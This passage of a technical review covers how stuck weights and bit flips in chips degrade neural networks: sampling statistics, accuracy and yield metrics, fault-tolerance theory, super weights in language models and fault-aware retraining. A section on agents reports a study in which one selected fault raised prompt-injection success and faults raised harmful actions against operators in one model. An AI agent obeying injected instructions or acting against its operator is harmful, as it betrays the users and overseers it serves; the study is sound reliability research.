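A margin of 1% means one percentage point, which is too wide when failures are rare. If 0.5% of the sampled faults are harmful, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% or close to zero. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point requires sampling about 960,000 faults at p = 0.5, if N is large enough.

The formula also treats every injection as a trial with the same chance of failure. Ruospo and colleagues compare this to a roadside check of seat belts. A random sample of drivers gives the overall share who wear one, but it may include too few young drivers to give a reliable estimate for them. Similarly, a sample of 16,625 faults gives a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence for ResNet-20 as a whole, but only about 27 of those faults fall in the first layer. The margin for that layer is about 25 percentage points at p = 0.5.

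Ruospo and colleagues sampled each combination of layer and bit position separately to get reliable figures for each. They used the trained weights to estimate which bits were likely to matter, which reduced the number of faults needed to 207,837, or 1.2% of the total. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) also group the numbers by value, because flipping the same bit can barely change one number and greatly change another. For weights, this cut the number of injections by a factor of 11 on average. Their method still assumes that only one bit flips at a time.

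This assumption is a serious limitation for stuck weights, because a chip can have thousands of them at once. Testing 9,604 faults one at a time shows how often a single fault does harm, but it doesn't give the accuracy of a chip that has all 9,604. Some of their errors may cancel out, and errors too small to matter individually may together change an answer. For such chips, each whole fault map counts as one sample, even if it contains 100,000 stuck weights.

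The number of maps needed depends on how much accuracy varies between them. If the standard deviation is s, estimating the mean to within e at 95% confidence takes roughly (1.96 s / e)² maps. For a one-point margin, that is about 96 maps if the standard deviation is five points and almost 3,500 if it is 30. Dangarikar and Merkel found standard deviations above 30 points in some of their five-run tests, which leaves the mean in those tests uncertain by at least 26 points either way. The original formula applies if each chip is given a yes-or-no result, such as whether it keeps 95% accuracy, and 9,604 is then the number of chips to simulate.

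### What to count

Studies most often plot accuracy against fault rate. In *FTT-NAS*, for instance, the image network ResNet-18 scores 94.7% with no faults, 64.8% with 4% of its weights stuck, and 17.8% with 8% stuck. Esposito and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy by the fault-free accuracy, so a drop from 94.7% to 64.8% is a relative loss of 31.6%. This makes it easier to compare networks that start from different accuracies.

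Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 images right on sound hardware. On a faulty chip, it gets 40 of those wrong but 40 of the other 100 right. Accuracy is still 90%, but at least 8% of the answers are different. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the hardware therefore count the answers that differ from the fault-free network's. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues do this for every pixel, since their network labels each part of a road scene. This count doesn't require correct labels, but a change from a wrong answer to the right one also counts as an error.

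Comparing answers is harder with language models, which usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so they can give different answers even without a fault. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) makes the model always choose the most likely next piece of text, so any difference from the fault-free answer must come from the injected fault.

Another measure is the share of runs with silent data corruption. Esposito and colleagues call a fault masked if it leaves the output unchanged, safe if it changes only the network's confidence, and critical if it changes the answer. Crashes form a separate group because they are not silent. The share depends on what counts as a run. A fault that changes the answer for one image in a test set of 10,000 corrupts 0.01% of runs if each run is a single image, but every run if each run is the whole test set.

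These measures are often averages over many chips, but a customer receives only one. The invented example below shows two networks, each tested on ten faulty chips.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each chip (%) | 97, 97, 97, 97, 96, 96, 96, 96, 62, 58 | 90, 90, 90, 89, 89, 89, 89, 88, 88, 88 |
| Mean accuracy (%) | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 15.4 | 0.8 |
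| Worst chip (%) | 58 | 88 |
| Chips with at least 85% | 8 | 10 |
| Chips with at least 95% | 8 | 0 |

Network A has a slightly better mean, but two of its chips are useless. If the product needs 85% accuracy, network B is the better choice because all ten of its chips pass. If it needs 95%, only network A is suitable, and the manufacturer must find and reject the two bad chips. Yield here means the share of chips that meet the required accuracy, including faulty chips that still work well enough.

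*Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators* (Sadi and Guin, 2020) proposes grading AI chips in this way. In its tests, accelerators with 5% of their processing elements faulty lost less than 1% accuracy, provided the faulty elements were switched off. *eFAT* (2023) likewise starts from a batch of faulty chips, each with its own fault map, and an accuracy limit the user sets. Yield is probably the most useful measure for a manufacturer, but it doesn't measure how badly the rejected chips perform.

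The worst chips matter most where a wrong answer could hurt someone. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the accuracy that only the worst k% of chips fall below, usually with k = 1. They study memristors whose conductance is slightly off target, rather than stuck. By searching deliberately, they found rare combinations of small errors that made the network wrong almost every time. Random simulation missed these combinations even after 100,000 runs, which were enough for the average to settle. They prefer the worst 1% as a design target because the absolute worst case may be too rare to occur. Estimating the 1% threshold still takes a large sample, since only about ten chips in 1,000 fall below it.

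### Why the gap between training and test accuracy is not enough

Fault injection is slow. Duddu and colleagues use a measure that doesn't require it, the generalisation gap, which is a network's accuracy on its training examples minus its accuracy on new ones. They read a larger gap as a sign of lower fault tolerance.

Networks that generalise well may also tolerate faults better. According to Duddu and colleagues, they tend to spread the work evenly across their units, so the others can make up for one that fails. Some training methods, such as adding noise or discouraging large weights, can improve both generalisation and fault tolerance. The gap between training and test accuracy might therefore offer a rough way to rank similar networks on the same hardware by fault tolerance.

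But the calculation leaves out the hardware. A network stored as 8-bit whole numbers can have the same gap as its 32-bit floating-point version, although a single stuck exponent bit can do far more damage to the floating-point version. Stutz and colleagues found, for example, that changing how they converted weights to 8-bit numbers had little effect on ordinary accuracy but a very large effect on accuracy after bit errors. Storing three copies of every weight and taking a majority vote would also make stuck bits much less harmful without changing the gap.

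The gap between training and test accuracy can also be small because the network does poorly on both. A network that guesses at random among ten classes scores about 10% on both training and test images, so its gap is close to zero. Duddu and colleagues also set random units and weights to zero and measured the test accuracy. Those experiments are better evidence of fault tolerance than the gap.

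### What a comparable result has to state

A fault rate means little without its unit. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) define the rate as the chance that a number in the network has exactly one wrong bit. With 8-bit numbers, a rate of 1% then corrupts 0.125% of the bits. Stutz and colleagues apply the rate to each bit, so the same 1% corrupts eight times as many bits. *FTT-NAS* measures some faults per weight and others per multiply-and-add operation. ResNet-18 has 64.8% accuracy with 4% of its weights stuck and a similar 63.4% with errors in 0.001% of its operations, although the first fault rate is 4,000 times the second.

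For other researchers to compare a result with their own, it should come with at least these details:

- the unit of the fault rate, and which layers or parts of the chip the faults can hit;
- the values at which the faulty elements stick, and how often each occurs;
- the number format, or for a memristor crossbar the way conductances represent weights;
- the number of independent fault maps, and whether the faults are scattered or clustered;
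- the spread between maps, ideally with the worst few per cent or the yield at a stated accuracy.

*State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics* (2026) defines the fault rate as the share of weights stuck in one named layer, each at either the lowest or the highest conductance. The faults are present from the start of training, and each run uses a new random fault map. With 10% of the weights stuck at the highest conductance, the network classifies handwritten digits with 89.93 ± 0.22% accuracy, and with 30% stuck, accuracy is 89.01 ± 0.42%. These means are less than one percentage point apart, so if the spread had been five points instead of under half a point, a few runs could not have shown whether the additional faults made any difference.

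## What stuck weights do to a network's answers

A stuck weight first changes the sum inside one unit, and how much this matters depends on the unit's other weights. Random faults largely average out when many weights contribute to the sum, but a unit that relies on one large weight fails if that weight is faulty. Some language models also rely this heavily on one particular weight out of billions, and setting it to zero ruins their output.

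### The sum inside one unit

A unit with weights w₁, w₂, … and inputs x₁, x₂, … adds up the products wᵢxᵢ. Suppose each weight is stuck at zero with probability p, independently of the others. Each product then keeps its value with probability 1 − p and otherwise becomes zero, so its mean is (1 − p)wᵢxᵢ. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is p(1 − p)wᵢ²xᵢ². Means add up, and so do the variances of independent quantities. With Σ for a sum over all the weights, the unit's total y has

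mean of y = (1 − p) Σ wᵢxᵢ

variance of y = p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The two networks compared earlier both score 10 when every input is 1, the first with a single weight of 10 and the second with ten weights of 1. If p is 1%, both scores have a mean of 9.9. The variance is 0.0099 × 100 = 0.99 for the first network and 0.0099 × 10 = 0.099 for the second, which gives standard deviations of about 1 and 0.3.

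An engineer can get the same benefit by splitting each weight into r equal copies of size wᵢ/r that all read the same input. This leaves the sum unchanged when there are no faults. In the variance caused by faults, each term wᵢ²xᵢ² becomes r × (wᵢ/r)²xᵢ² = wᵢ²xᵢ²/r. The variance therefore falls by a factor of r and the standard deviation by the square root of r, so four copies halve the typical error but require four times as many weights. The mean still shrinks by the same share p. In an output layer this does little harm, because it affects all the scores alike and the highest one usually stays highest.

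The effects of stuck weights don't average out when one weight supplies most of a class's score. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of 100 inputs, all equal to 1. Each weight is 0.05 for the right class and 0.03 for the wrong one, so the scores are 5 and 3. With 10% of the weights stuck at zero, the right class leads by 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and a wrong answer is practically impossible. Now suppose that one weight of 4 supplies most of the right class's score and the other 99 weights share the remaining 1. On one chip in ten, the large weight is stuck at zero, and the right class scores about 0.9 against 2.7 for the wrong one.

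El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) use the same two extremes in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. The variance of the output is about p/n if it averages n inputs, but about p for any n if it copies one input and ignores the rest. They also point out that, for permanent faults, this variance is the spread between different chips. In the example above, nine chips in ten always get that input right and the tenth always gets it wrong.

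The derivation assumes that weights fail independently. If the failures of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, splitting reduces the variance only to (1 + (r − 1)ρ)/r of its original value. For ten copies and a correlation of 0.2, that is 28% instead of 10%. Splitting doesn't reduce the variance at all if the copies always fail together, for instance because they share a line that breaks.

It also assumes that the weights stick at zero. If they stick at some other value c, the variance becomes p(1 − p) Σ (wᵢ − c)²xᵢ², so it depends on the distance between the stuck value and the correct one. For a weight of 0.05, sticking at 1 produces 361 times as much variance as sticking at 0. Splitting a weight can even increase the variance. A weight of 0.8 that sticks at 1 is off by only 0.2, but if the chip stores it as four copies of 0.2, each copy that sticks at 1 is off by 0.8. To keep the benefit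 of splitting, the designer also has to shrink the quantization scale so that a stuck copy can reach only a quarter of the original maximum.

### From graceful degradation to guarantees

Brains lose cells without visible loss of function, and many early researchers expected artificial networks to degrade as gracefully, losing a little accuracy with each failed part. In 1995, Dhananjay Phatak and Israel Koren made this expectation more precise by separating complete fault tolerance, in which a network survives every possible single fault, from partial fault tolerance, in which it survives only some of them. The networks they studied already had good partial tolerance, but complete tolerance required at least threefold redundancy and usually much more. Two copies are too few because a copy stuck at the opposite of its proper value can cancel the healthy one, so a third is needed to restore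 the sum.

In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) also argue that fault tolerance is not inherent to neural networks, because a network with only the minimum number of units for its task cannot lose any of them. Networks can survive faults because designers nearly always give them more units than they need. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui measure this surplus as spare accuracy. If a network's output is always within ε′ of the correct value and the user can accept an error of ε, faults may add up to ε − ε′ of error.

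For a network with a single layer of units between input and output, they prove that any N units can fall silent as long as

N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

where w_max is the largest weight, ignoring its sign, from those units to the output. The units' outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the network is accurate to within 0.04, the user accepts 0.10 and the largest weight is 0.01, then any six units can fail. If a single weight is 0.1, the guarantee covers no failures at all, however small the other weights are.

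A faulty unit can also send wrong values instead of sending nothing. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call such a unit Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may send anything. If its values are unlimited, no network can tolerate even one such unit, because a large enough value will determine the output regardless of the other units. They therefore assume a limit C on the values a connection can carry.

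In a deeper network, the later layers pass the error on and may enlarge it. This depends on the Lipschitz constant K, the steepest slope of the function that a unit applies to its sum. If the sum changes by some amount, the output changes by at most K times as much. K is 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, and 1 for the function that turns negative sums into zero. In a network of L layers, one Byzantine unit in layer l changes the output by at most

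C × w_out × (K N w for layer l + 1) × … × (K N w for layer L)

Here w_out is the largest weight into the output, N is the number of units in a layer, and w is the largest weight into that layer. The effects of several faulty units add up.

For example, suppose a network has two layers of 100 sigmoid units, with C = 1, weights of at most 0.1 into the second layer and output weights of at most 0.01. A Byzantine unit in the second layer changes the output by at most 0.01. An error from a Byzantine unit in the first layer may grow by a factor of 1/4 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5 as it passes through the second, so the limit is 0.025. Ten more layers like the second would multiply that limit by about 9,500. If the largest weight into each of these layers were below 0.04, the factor would be less than 1 and the error would shrink at each layer.

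The same reasoning covers stuck weights. If a stuck weight makes its unit's sum wrong by some amount, the unit's output is wrong by at most K times that amount. In the earlier 8-bit example, a stuck bit made a sum wrong by 1.28, which would change a sigmoid unit's output by at most 0.32. Small weights and gentle slopes therefore both help, but small weights need more units to reach the same sum. A unit with a gentle slope also distinguishes less sharply between inputs, so the network may need longer training or more units.

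### Typical errors in wide networks

These limits are exact because some combination of network, input and faults can reach them, but that combination is unlikely. The failing units must all have the largest weight and be fully active, their errors must have the same sign, and every later unit must operate at the steepest part of its curve. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are random.

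El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, therefore use the average weight in the formula instead of the largest. They have in mind, for example, a satellite chip with 150 units that may lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of 50 lost units, too many to test. In their experiments on random networks and networks that read digits, low and evenly spread weights were among the main features of robust networks.

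The 2019 definition relaxes the requirement further. A network is fault tolerant if the chance that faults raise its loss by ε or more is at most δ. Even this is hard to check in general. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that estimating the average error to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

They avoid this problem by assuming that failures are rare (at most about one unit in 1,000), that every layer has at least a hundred or so units, and that neighbouring units compute similar things. Each failure then has a small effect on the output, and the total effect is the sum of these. The variance of the output is roughly p times the sum of the squared effects of losing each unit, which is the formula for a single unit with "effect on the output" in place of wᵢxᵢ. In a layer of n similar units, each effect is about 1/n, so the n squares add up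 to about 1/n, and doubling the width halves the variance that the layer contributes. A narrow layer therefore contributes more variance, even if all the others are wide.

To test the formula, the researchers trained small digit-reading networks with different amounts of dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so prepares a network for losing them. They used the formula to predict which of two networks had trained with more dropout. The predictions were wrong for 3.6% of the pairs, compared with about a quarter or more when they used a worst-case bound. The variance fell as 1/n when they widened a layer.

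The argument is weakest where it assumes that neighbouring units are alike. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues add penalties to the loss to make them alike. The approximation can also fail for units that turn negative sums into zero, because that function has a sharp corner. The result therefore explains well why wide networks often cope with random faults, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained in the usual way will do so.

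### Which bit sticks, and at what value

Experiments with digital weights confirm that faults in high bits do far more harm than faults in low ones. Kundu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then fixed bits of its weights at 0 or 1. Without faults, the network read 97.72% of the digits correctly. Faults in the lowest bits reduced accuracy the least. With faults in the seventh bit, the highest, accuracy averaged 10.15% for stuck-at-0 and 11.13% for stuck-at-1, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

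Both stuck values did about the same damage because one ruins negative weights, the other ruins positive weights, and a trained network normally has many of both.

Manufacturers can use the difference between high and low bits when they decide which parts of a chip to switch off. *Special Session* (2021) tested the image-recognition network AlexNet with simulated faults in the circuits that compute the low-order bits of each product. It recommends switching off any processing element with a fault in its high-order circuits, while elements with only low-order faults can stay in use up to a limit. It also recommends choosing which elements to switch off so that the remaining faulty ones aren't close together.

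When all the weights are positive, it matters whether a bit is stuck at 0 or at 1. In *RescueSNN*, Putra, Hanif and Shafique (2023) simulated a spiking network of 400 units with weights between 0 and 1. Stuck-at-1 faults reduced accuracy more than stuck-at-0 faults, which sometimes had almost no effect. A bit stuck at 0 can only lower a weight, so the unit needs more input pulses before it fires. If it then misses a digit, another unit that recognises the same digit may fire instead. A bit stuck at 1 can only raise a weight, so the unit starts to fire for the wrong digits.

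Putra and colleagues saw the same pattern with faulty units. Units that could no longer fire did tolerable damage, but those that could not reset after firing kept sending pulses and dominated the classification. This fits the theory, in which a silent unit removes only its own contribution, while a unit that sends wrong values can outweigh healthy ones.

A pair of stuck memristors can reduce accuracy more when the two devices stick at different conductances than when they stick at the same one. *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array and their Correction* simulated a circuit that reads 96.67% of digits correctly without faults. When both devices in each damaged pair stuck at the same conductance, making the weight zero, most patterns of damage left accuracy above 90% until about 300 of the first array's 3,250 pairs were faulty. When the two devices stuck at different conductances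 within the normal range, a similar amount of damage pushed accuracy below 60%. Fault studies that set every faulty weight to zero therefore simulate only the less damaging of these two faults.

### Which layer, and how the faults cluster

In theory, either early or late layers could be more vulnerable, because an error in an early layer has more chances both to grow and to fade. Sawal and Wong (2025), in *Application of Machine Learning for Correcting Defect-induced Neuromorphic Circuit Inference Errors*, damaged each of the four arrays of a digit-reading circuit in turn, with defects in the shape of circles, rings, rows, columns and checkerboards. Which array was most vulnerable depended on the shape of the defect. Solid circles and rows did the most harm in the last array, while rings and damage that spared only a central circle did more harm in the first.

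The arrays differ in size, which complicates the comparison. Based on the number of units in each layer, the first array has 3,250 weights and the last has 90, so a defect that covers a fifth of an array destroys about 650 weights in the first and 18 in the last. Each of those 18 weights directly affects a digit's score, and no later layer can correct the result.

Sawal and Wong trace one such error. The circuit correctly classifies an image as a 6 until a circular defect covers 20% of the last array. The defect lowers the score for 6. It also sets a strongly negative weight to zero, which raises the score for 7, and the circuit answers 7. At 30% coverage it answers 8. A weight stuck at zero can therefore cause a mistake by raising the score for a wrong answer as well as by lowering the score for the right one.

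The effect of clustering is easiest to see in that last array, which has nine weights for each of the ten digits. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that nine weights stick at zero. If they belong to nine different digits, each of those digits loses one of its nine contributions, and the network may still do well. If all nine belong to the same digit, that digit's score is always zero. The network can then hardly ever give that answer, so it loses about a tenth of its accuracy if all digits are equally common. Sawal and Wong used only regular shapes, with no randomly scattered defects for comparison, so their results don't show how much harm clustering adds.

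A single fault can cause a cluster of errors, depending on how the chip divides the work. In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, a 2019 study of networks that use very short numbers, the first layer of an image-recognition network has 64 channels, each of which looks for one kind of feature. A processing element whose output is stuck at 0 wipes out one channel if the chip has 64 elements, but 32 channels if it has only two. Average accuracy fell as the number of elements shrank. Accuracy also depended on which channels shared the faulty element, so assigning channels to elements differently could reduce the damage without any repair.

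The position of a faulty element within its column can matter too. In the 4 × 4 grid that Kundu and colleagues modelled, faults in the arithmetic circuits generally caused wrong outputs more often the closer they were to the bottom of the column, where the finished sum comes out. In one exception, a stuck bit added 256 to a sum four times. The total, 1,024, wraps round to zero in a 10-bit register, so no error was left in the sum.

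### Faulty weights in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of an answer. Huang and colleagues injected single bit flips into three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 13 sets of tasks. Averaged over the three models, a single wrong bit lowered accuracy by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning questions and up to 5.01 on tasks that require longer answers.

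In long answers, a fault in a stored weight did more harm than a momentary calculation error. On a programming test, the three models averaged 42.43% without faults, 40.18% with a calculation error while the model read the question, and 38.23% with a weight bit flipped from that stage onwards. The calculation error happens once and may have no lasting effect, whereas a flipped weight, like a stuck one, is used to compute every later token. On multiple-choice questions, where the first token is usually the whole answer, the two kinds of fault lowered scores by about the same amount.

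Huang and colleagues used calculation errors to test whether the location of an error matters, so their results apply to stuck weights only indirectly. In one of the models, accuracy on science questions was between 81.26% and 82.21% when the error occurred in any of the first 29 blocks of layers, and just over 80% when it occurred in one of the last three. They attribute this to self-correction, since an error in an early block passes through many later blocks that can dampen it. Within the last block, the most sensitive part was the down-projection, a matrix that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. They suggest that compression concentrates the error, while the matrix that expands the list dilutes it.

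The top exponent bit was again the most dangerous. It is normally 0, so flipping it has the same effect as sticking it at 1. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model got 62.79% right when this bit was flipped in a 16-bit floating-point number, and at least 80.46% when any other bit was flipped. Flipping some of the other bits gave scores as high as 92.89%, well above the model's normal 84%, so chance or the choice of questions must account for several points in this experiment.

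Recovery also depended on the number format. Networks with quantized integer weights recovered best, followed by those with float16, float32 and bfloat16 weights. Bfloat16 and float32 both have eight exponent bits, but bfloat16 has 16 bits in total and float32 has 32. A randomly placed fault therefore hits the exponent half the time in bfloat16 and a quarter of the time in float32.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which a small component, the router, sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, a flipped weight bit lowered such a model's score on the science questions by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for an ordinary model from the same family. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active, so most faults were in weights that the model did not use. A permanently stuck weight in an unused expert would take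 effect whenever the router later chose that expert.

The average also doesn't show how much the effect of a fault varies between parts of these models. The router has less than 0.1% of the weights, but one error there can send tokens to the wrong experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to how the model works. A stuck weight in one of those is presumably much more dangerous than one in an ordinary expert.

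### A single indispensable weight

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study from research on making language models smaller, found that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing. A stuck-at-zero fault in the same weight would have the same effect, because removing a weight means setting it to zero.

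Size alone does not make a weight indispensable. According to Apple's account of work by Yu and colleagues, Llama-7B stops producing meaningful text without its one super weight, but loses only a little quality without thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger. Unlike those weights, the super weight produces a rare and very large activation that persists through the layers that follow. Yu and colleagues find super weights by running the model once and looking for this activation.

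Not every model seems to have such a weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the removal experiment on ten models and confirmed the effect in several, including two sizes of OLMo, an open research model. But removing the largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm, even though Qwen's largest weight (1.20) is bigger than the largest in the smaller OLMo (0.83). The test selected weights by size, so it could have missed a critical weight of ordinary size in these two models.

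A single random fault will almost never hit the super weight, which is one of seven billion, so an experiment with thousands of random injections can easily miss it. But if 1% of weights are stuck at zero, independently of each other, about one chip in 100 loses the super weight, however many other weights the model has. The average over chips would look good even though that one chip would be useless. An attacker who can choose which bit to change can target the super weight deliberately.

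### Agents with one corrupted weight

An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a file system and reading the results before choosing the next step. The extra steps give a fault more chances to do damage, but they also let the agent notice a mistake and try again. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) compared these effects in 6,814 runs of 218 tasks, with a fault in more than 4,300 of the runs.

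For each faulty run, the researchers picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left them flipped until the run ended. They chose two bits because the error-correcting memory in modern AI chips can usually repair a single flipped bit. This fault resembles two stuck bits in that the model uses the same wrong weight at every step. However, flipping always makes both bits wrong, while two bits stuck at random values are both wrong only a quarter of the time. Reloading the model would also correct the flipped bits but not stuck ones.

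The largest set of runs used HomeBench, in which the agent turns instructions into commands for devices in a smart home. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 75.6% of tasks exactly right without faults and 71.4% with them, while its average output grew by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens per run. Most runs with faults were still close to normal length. Across all three sets of tasks, 96% of the additional tokens came from runs with what Rubey and colleagues call token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. A sudden jump in output length could therefore be a useful warning sign of this kind of fault.

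In AgentDojo, where agents could take several steps to complete a task, they never recovered from a token storm. They sometimes recovered from a malformed tool call, which is a request that breaks the tool's required format. Some agents detected that nothing had changed and sent a corrected call, while others compared the call with the tool's description and found the mismatch. The two Qwen models completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with such an error, but the third model, Granite4.1-30B, did so in only 3.3%. Rubey and colleagues don't report matching figures for malformed calls in fault-free runs, so the fault may not have caused some of these errors.

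Other faults are harder to notice. In some runs the model wrote fluently and used its tools in the correct format, but it misread a number, changed a payment without reason or sent a warning to the wrong person. A format check would miss all of these errors. Rubey and colleagues show examples but do not establish how common such errors are.

They also tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. On average, random faults barely changed how often the attacks succeeded. For Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 32.7% without faults and 32.5% with them, and for the other two models it changed by less than two percentage points. The researchers then took one fault that had led to a successful attack and ran the model with that fault on all the AgentDojo tasks. The fault raised the attacks' success rate from 31% to 43% overall, and from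 57% to 92% on tasks that involve the messaging service Slack. Ordinary performance did not drop, as the model completed 58% of tasks with the fault and 56% without it.

The researchers picked this fault for its bad effect, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how often they occur. It is still a concern for anyone who screens hardware by checking whether a model performs its task, because this damaged model would have passed.

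The evidence on harmful behaviour is weaker. In scenarios that tempt an agent to act against its operator, faults raised the share of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, but lowered it slightly for the other two models. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effect of faults from the normal variation between runs.

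## Training networks to work around stuck weights

Training can recover more accuracy on a chip with stuck weights when the rest of the network carries the information lost to the faults, and when the training program has a map of the faults. The map lets the program fit the network to that chip. Without it, the program has to prepare the network for many possible faults at once, and the result suits each chip less well.

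### What the gradient can reach

Suppose W holds the weights that the program tries to store, S holds the values at which faulty weights are stuck, and M contains a 1 for each sound weight and a 0 for each stuck one. The weights the chip actually uses are

W_eff = M * W + (1 − M) * S

where * multiplies matching entries. Fang and Wang (2026), in *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training*, describe stuck devices in analog chips with the same formula in different letters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L is

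∂L/∂W = M * ∂L/∂W_eff

A working weight gets its usual gradient and a stuck weight gets a gradient of zero, because changing the value the program writes to a stuck position doesn't change the chip's output.

A unit with two inputs shows how much the sound weights can do. Suppose it should compute 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The first weight is stuck at zero. If the second weight is w, the output is wrong by 0.6x₁ + (0.6 − w)x₂, and the mean squared error is

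0.36 + 1.2r(0.6 − w) + (0.6 − w)²

Retraining moves w from 0.6 to 0.6(1 + r), where its gradient is zero, and changes the error from 0.36 to 0.36(1 − r²).

If the inputs are unrelated, r is 0 and retraining doesn't reduce the error. If r is 0.8, the best second weight is 1.08 and the error falls to 0.13. If the two inputs are identical, the second weight doubles to 1.2 and the error disappears. Retraining recovers the part of the lost input that the other input duplicates. The same holds if the first weight sticks at some other value c, but the remaining error is then (0.6 − c)²(1 − r²), which is smaller when c is closer to 0.6.

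### Faults the software does not know about

The masked gradient is correct only if the program computes it with the chip's actual weights. Suppose the program trains on a separate, healthy computer and has no record that the first weight is stuck. In its copy of the network, both weights are 0.6, and the loss and every gradient are zero. The second weight therefore stays at 0.6, and the chip's error stays at 0.36 however long training continues.

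Running the forward pass on the faulty chip helps because the measured loss then includes the fault. In a network with more than one layer, the backward pass can still miscalculate the updates to earlier weights, because it uses the later weights to compute them. For example, the memristor pair from the earlier table should have a weight of 0.3 but is stuck at −0.7. It multiplies the output of an earlier unit, which has an input of 1 and a weight u of 1, so the final output is −0.7 instead of 0.3.

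The output is too low. The program calculates the change to u as if the later weight were 0.3, so it raises u, which lowers the output further. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, u moves to 1.03 and the output to −0.721. With the real weight of −0.7, the program would have lowered u to 0.93 and raised the output to −0.651. The program also raises its own copy of the stuck weight from 0.3 to 0.4. This doesn't change the weight in memory, but it makes the next wrong step for u larger.

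The training program can find the stuck values without a separate fault map by reading the weights back from memory before each backward pass. This doesn't work if the fault is in the chip's arithmetic, because the chip would also miscalculate the gradients. Ait Alama and colleagues therefore retrain the network on fault-free hardware. Their program simulates the fault in the forward pass, computes the gradients, and sends the finished weights back to the faulty chip.

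### Fitting a network to one chip

The best-known method for a known fault map is the fault-aware pruning that *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults* introduced in 2018 for systolic arrays. It works as follows:

1. A test after manufacture locates the faulty processing elements.
2. The program works out which weights each faulty element would handle. The assignment is fixed, so this takes only a simple calculation.
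3. The program sets those weights to zero and switches on a bypass around each faulty element, so the running sum passes it unchanged. The bypass circuits add about 9% to the area.
4. If there is time for retraining, the program runs ordinary training on the whole network but resets the pruned weights to zero after each round of updates.

Without the bypass, four faulty elements nearly halved the accuracy of the speech-recognition network. With it, Zhang and colleagues found that the speech and handwritten-digit networks lost negligible accuracy when a quarter of all elements were faulty, even without retraining. When half were faulty, pruning alone was not enough, but retraining brought the speech network back to within 0.1% of its original accuracy.

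AlexNet lost much more accuracy from pruning alone, and retraining still left a loss of 8% with half the elements faulty. One reason is that a faulty element removes a whole block of a convolutional filter instead of a single weight. Each experiment used ten random placements of the faults, so the results don't cover clustered faults.

Pruning reduces accuracy less if the weights on the faulty elements are unimportant. *eFAT* describes an extension called fault-aware mapping, which rearranges the network to put unimportant weights there. The program can list a layer's outputs in any order, as long as it rearranges the next layer's weights to match. For instance, swapping two outputs might give a faulty element a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.5. However, the swap moves all the weights of both outputs, so it can put an important weight on a different faulty element. With many faults, no arrangement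 avoids every loss, and accuracy still falls.

Ait Alama and colleagues cancel some faults completely by rearranging the weights. Suppose the sign bit of one weight register is stuck at "negative". If the weight meant for that register is negative, nothing needs to change. If it is positive, the program searches the same column for a negative weight and swaps the two inputs, so that the negative weight lands in the faulty register. If the column has no negative weight, the program reverses the sign of every weight in the column, then reverses the sign of the column's result. In exact arithmetic, none of these steps changes the network's answer.

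They treat exponent bits stuck at 0 in a similar way. The program scales the weights down until the faulty bit would be 0 anyway, then scales the results back up. In 32-bit floating point this restored the original accuracy, and in the 16-bit formats the error rate rose by less than 0.5% of its original value on average. The corrections add 17.8% to the running time. But they tested only one stuck bit at a time, and they list no remedy for an exponent bit stuck at 1 in a weight register, a much more damaging fault.

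*FAQ* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) changes how the program rounds each weight in networks with whole-number weights. A faulty memory location can still hold some values correctly, so the program stores the closest value that the location can hold.

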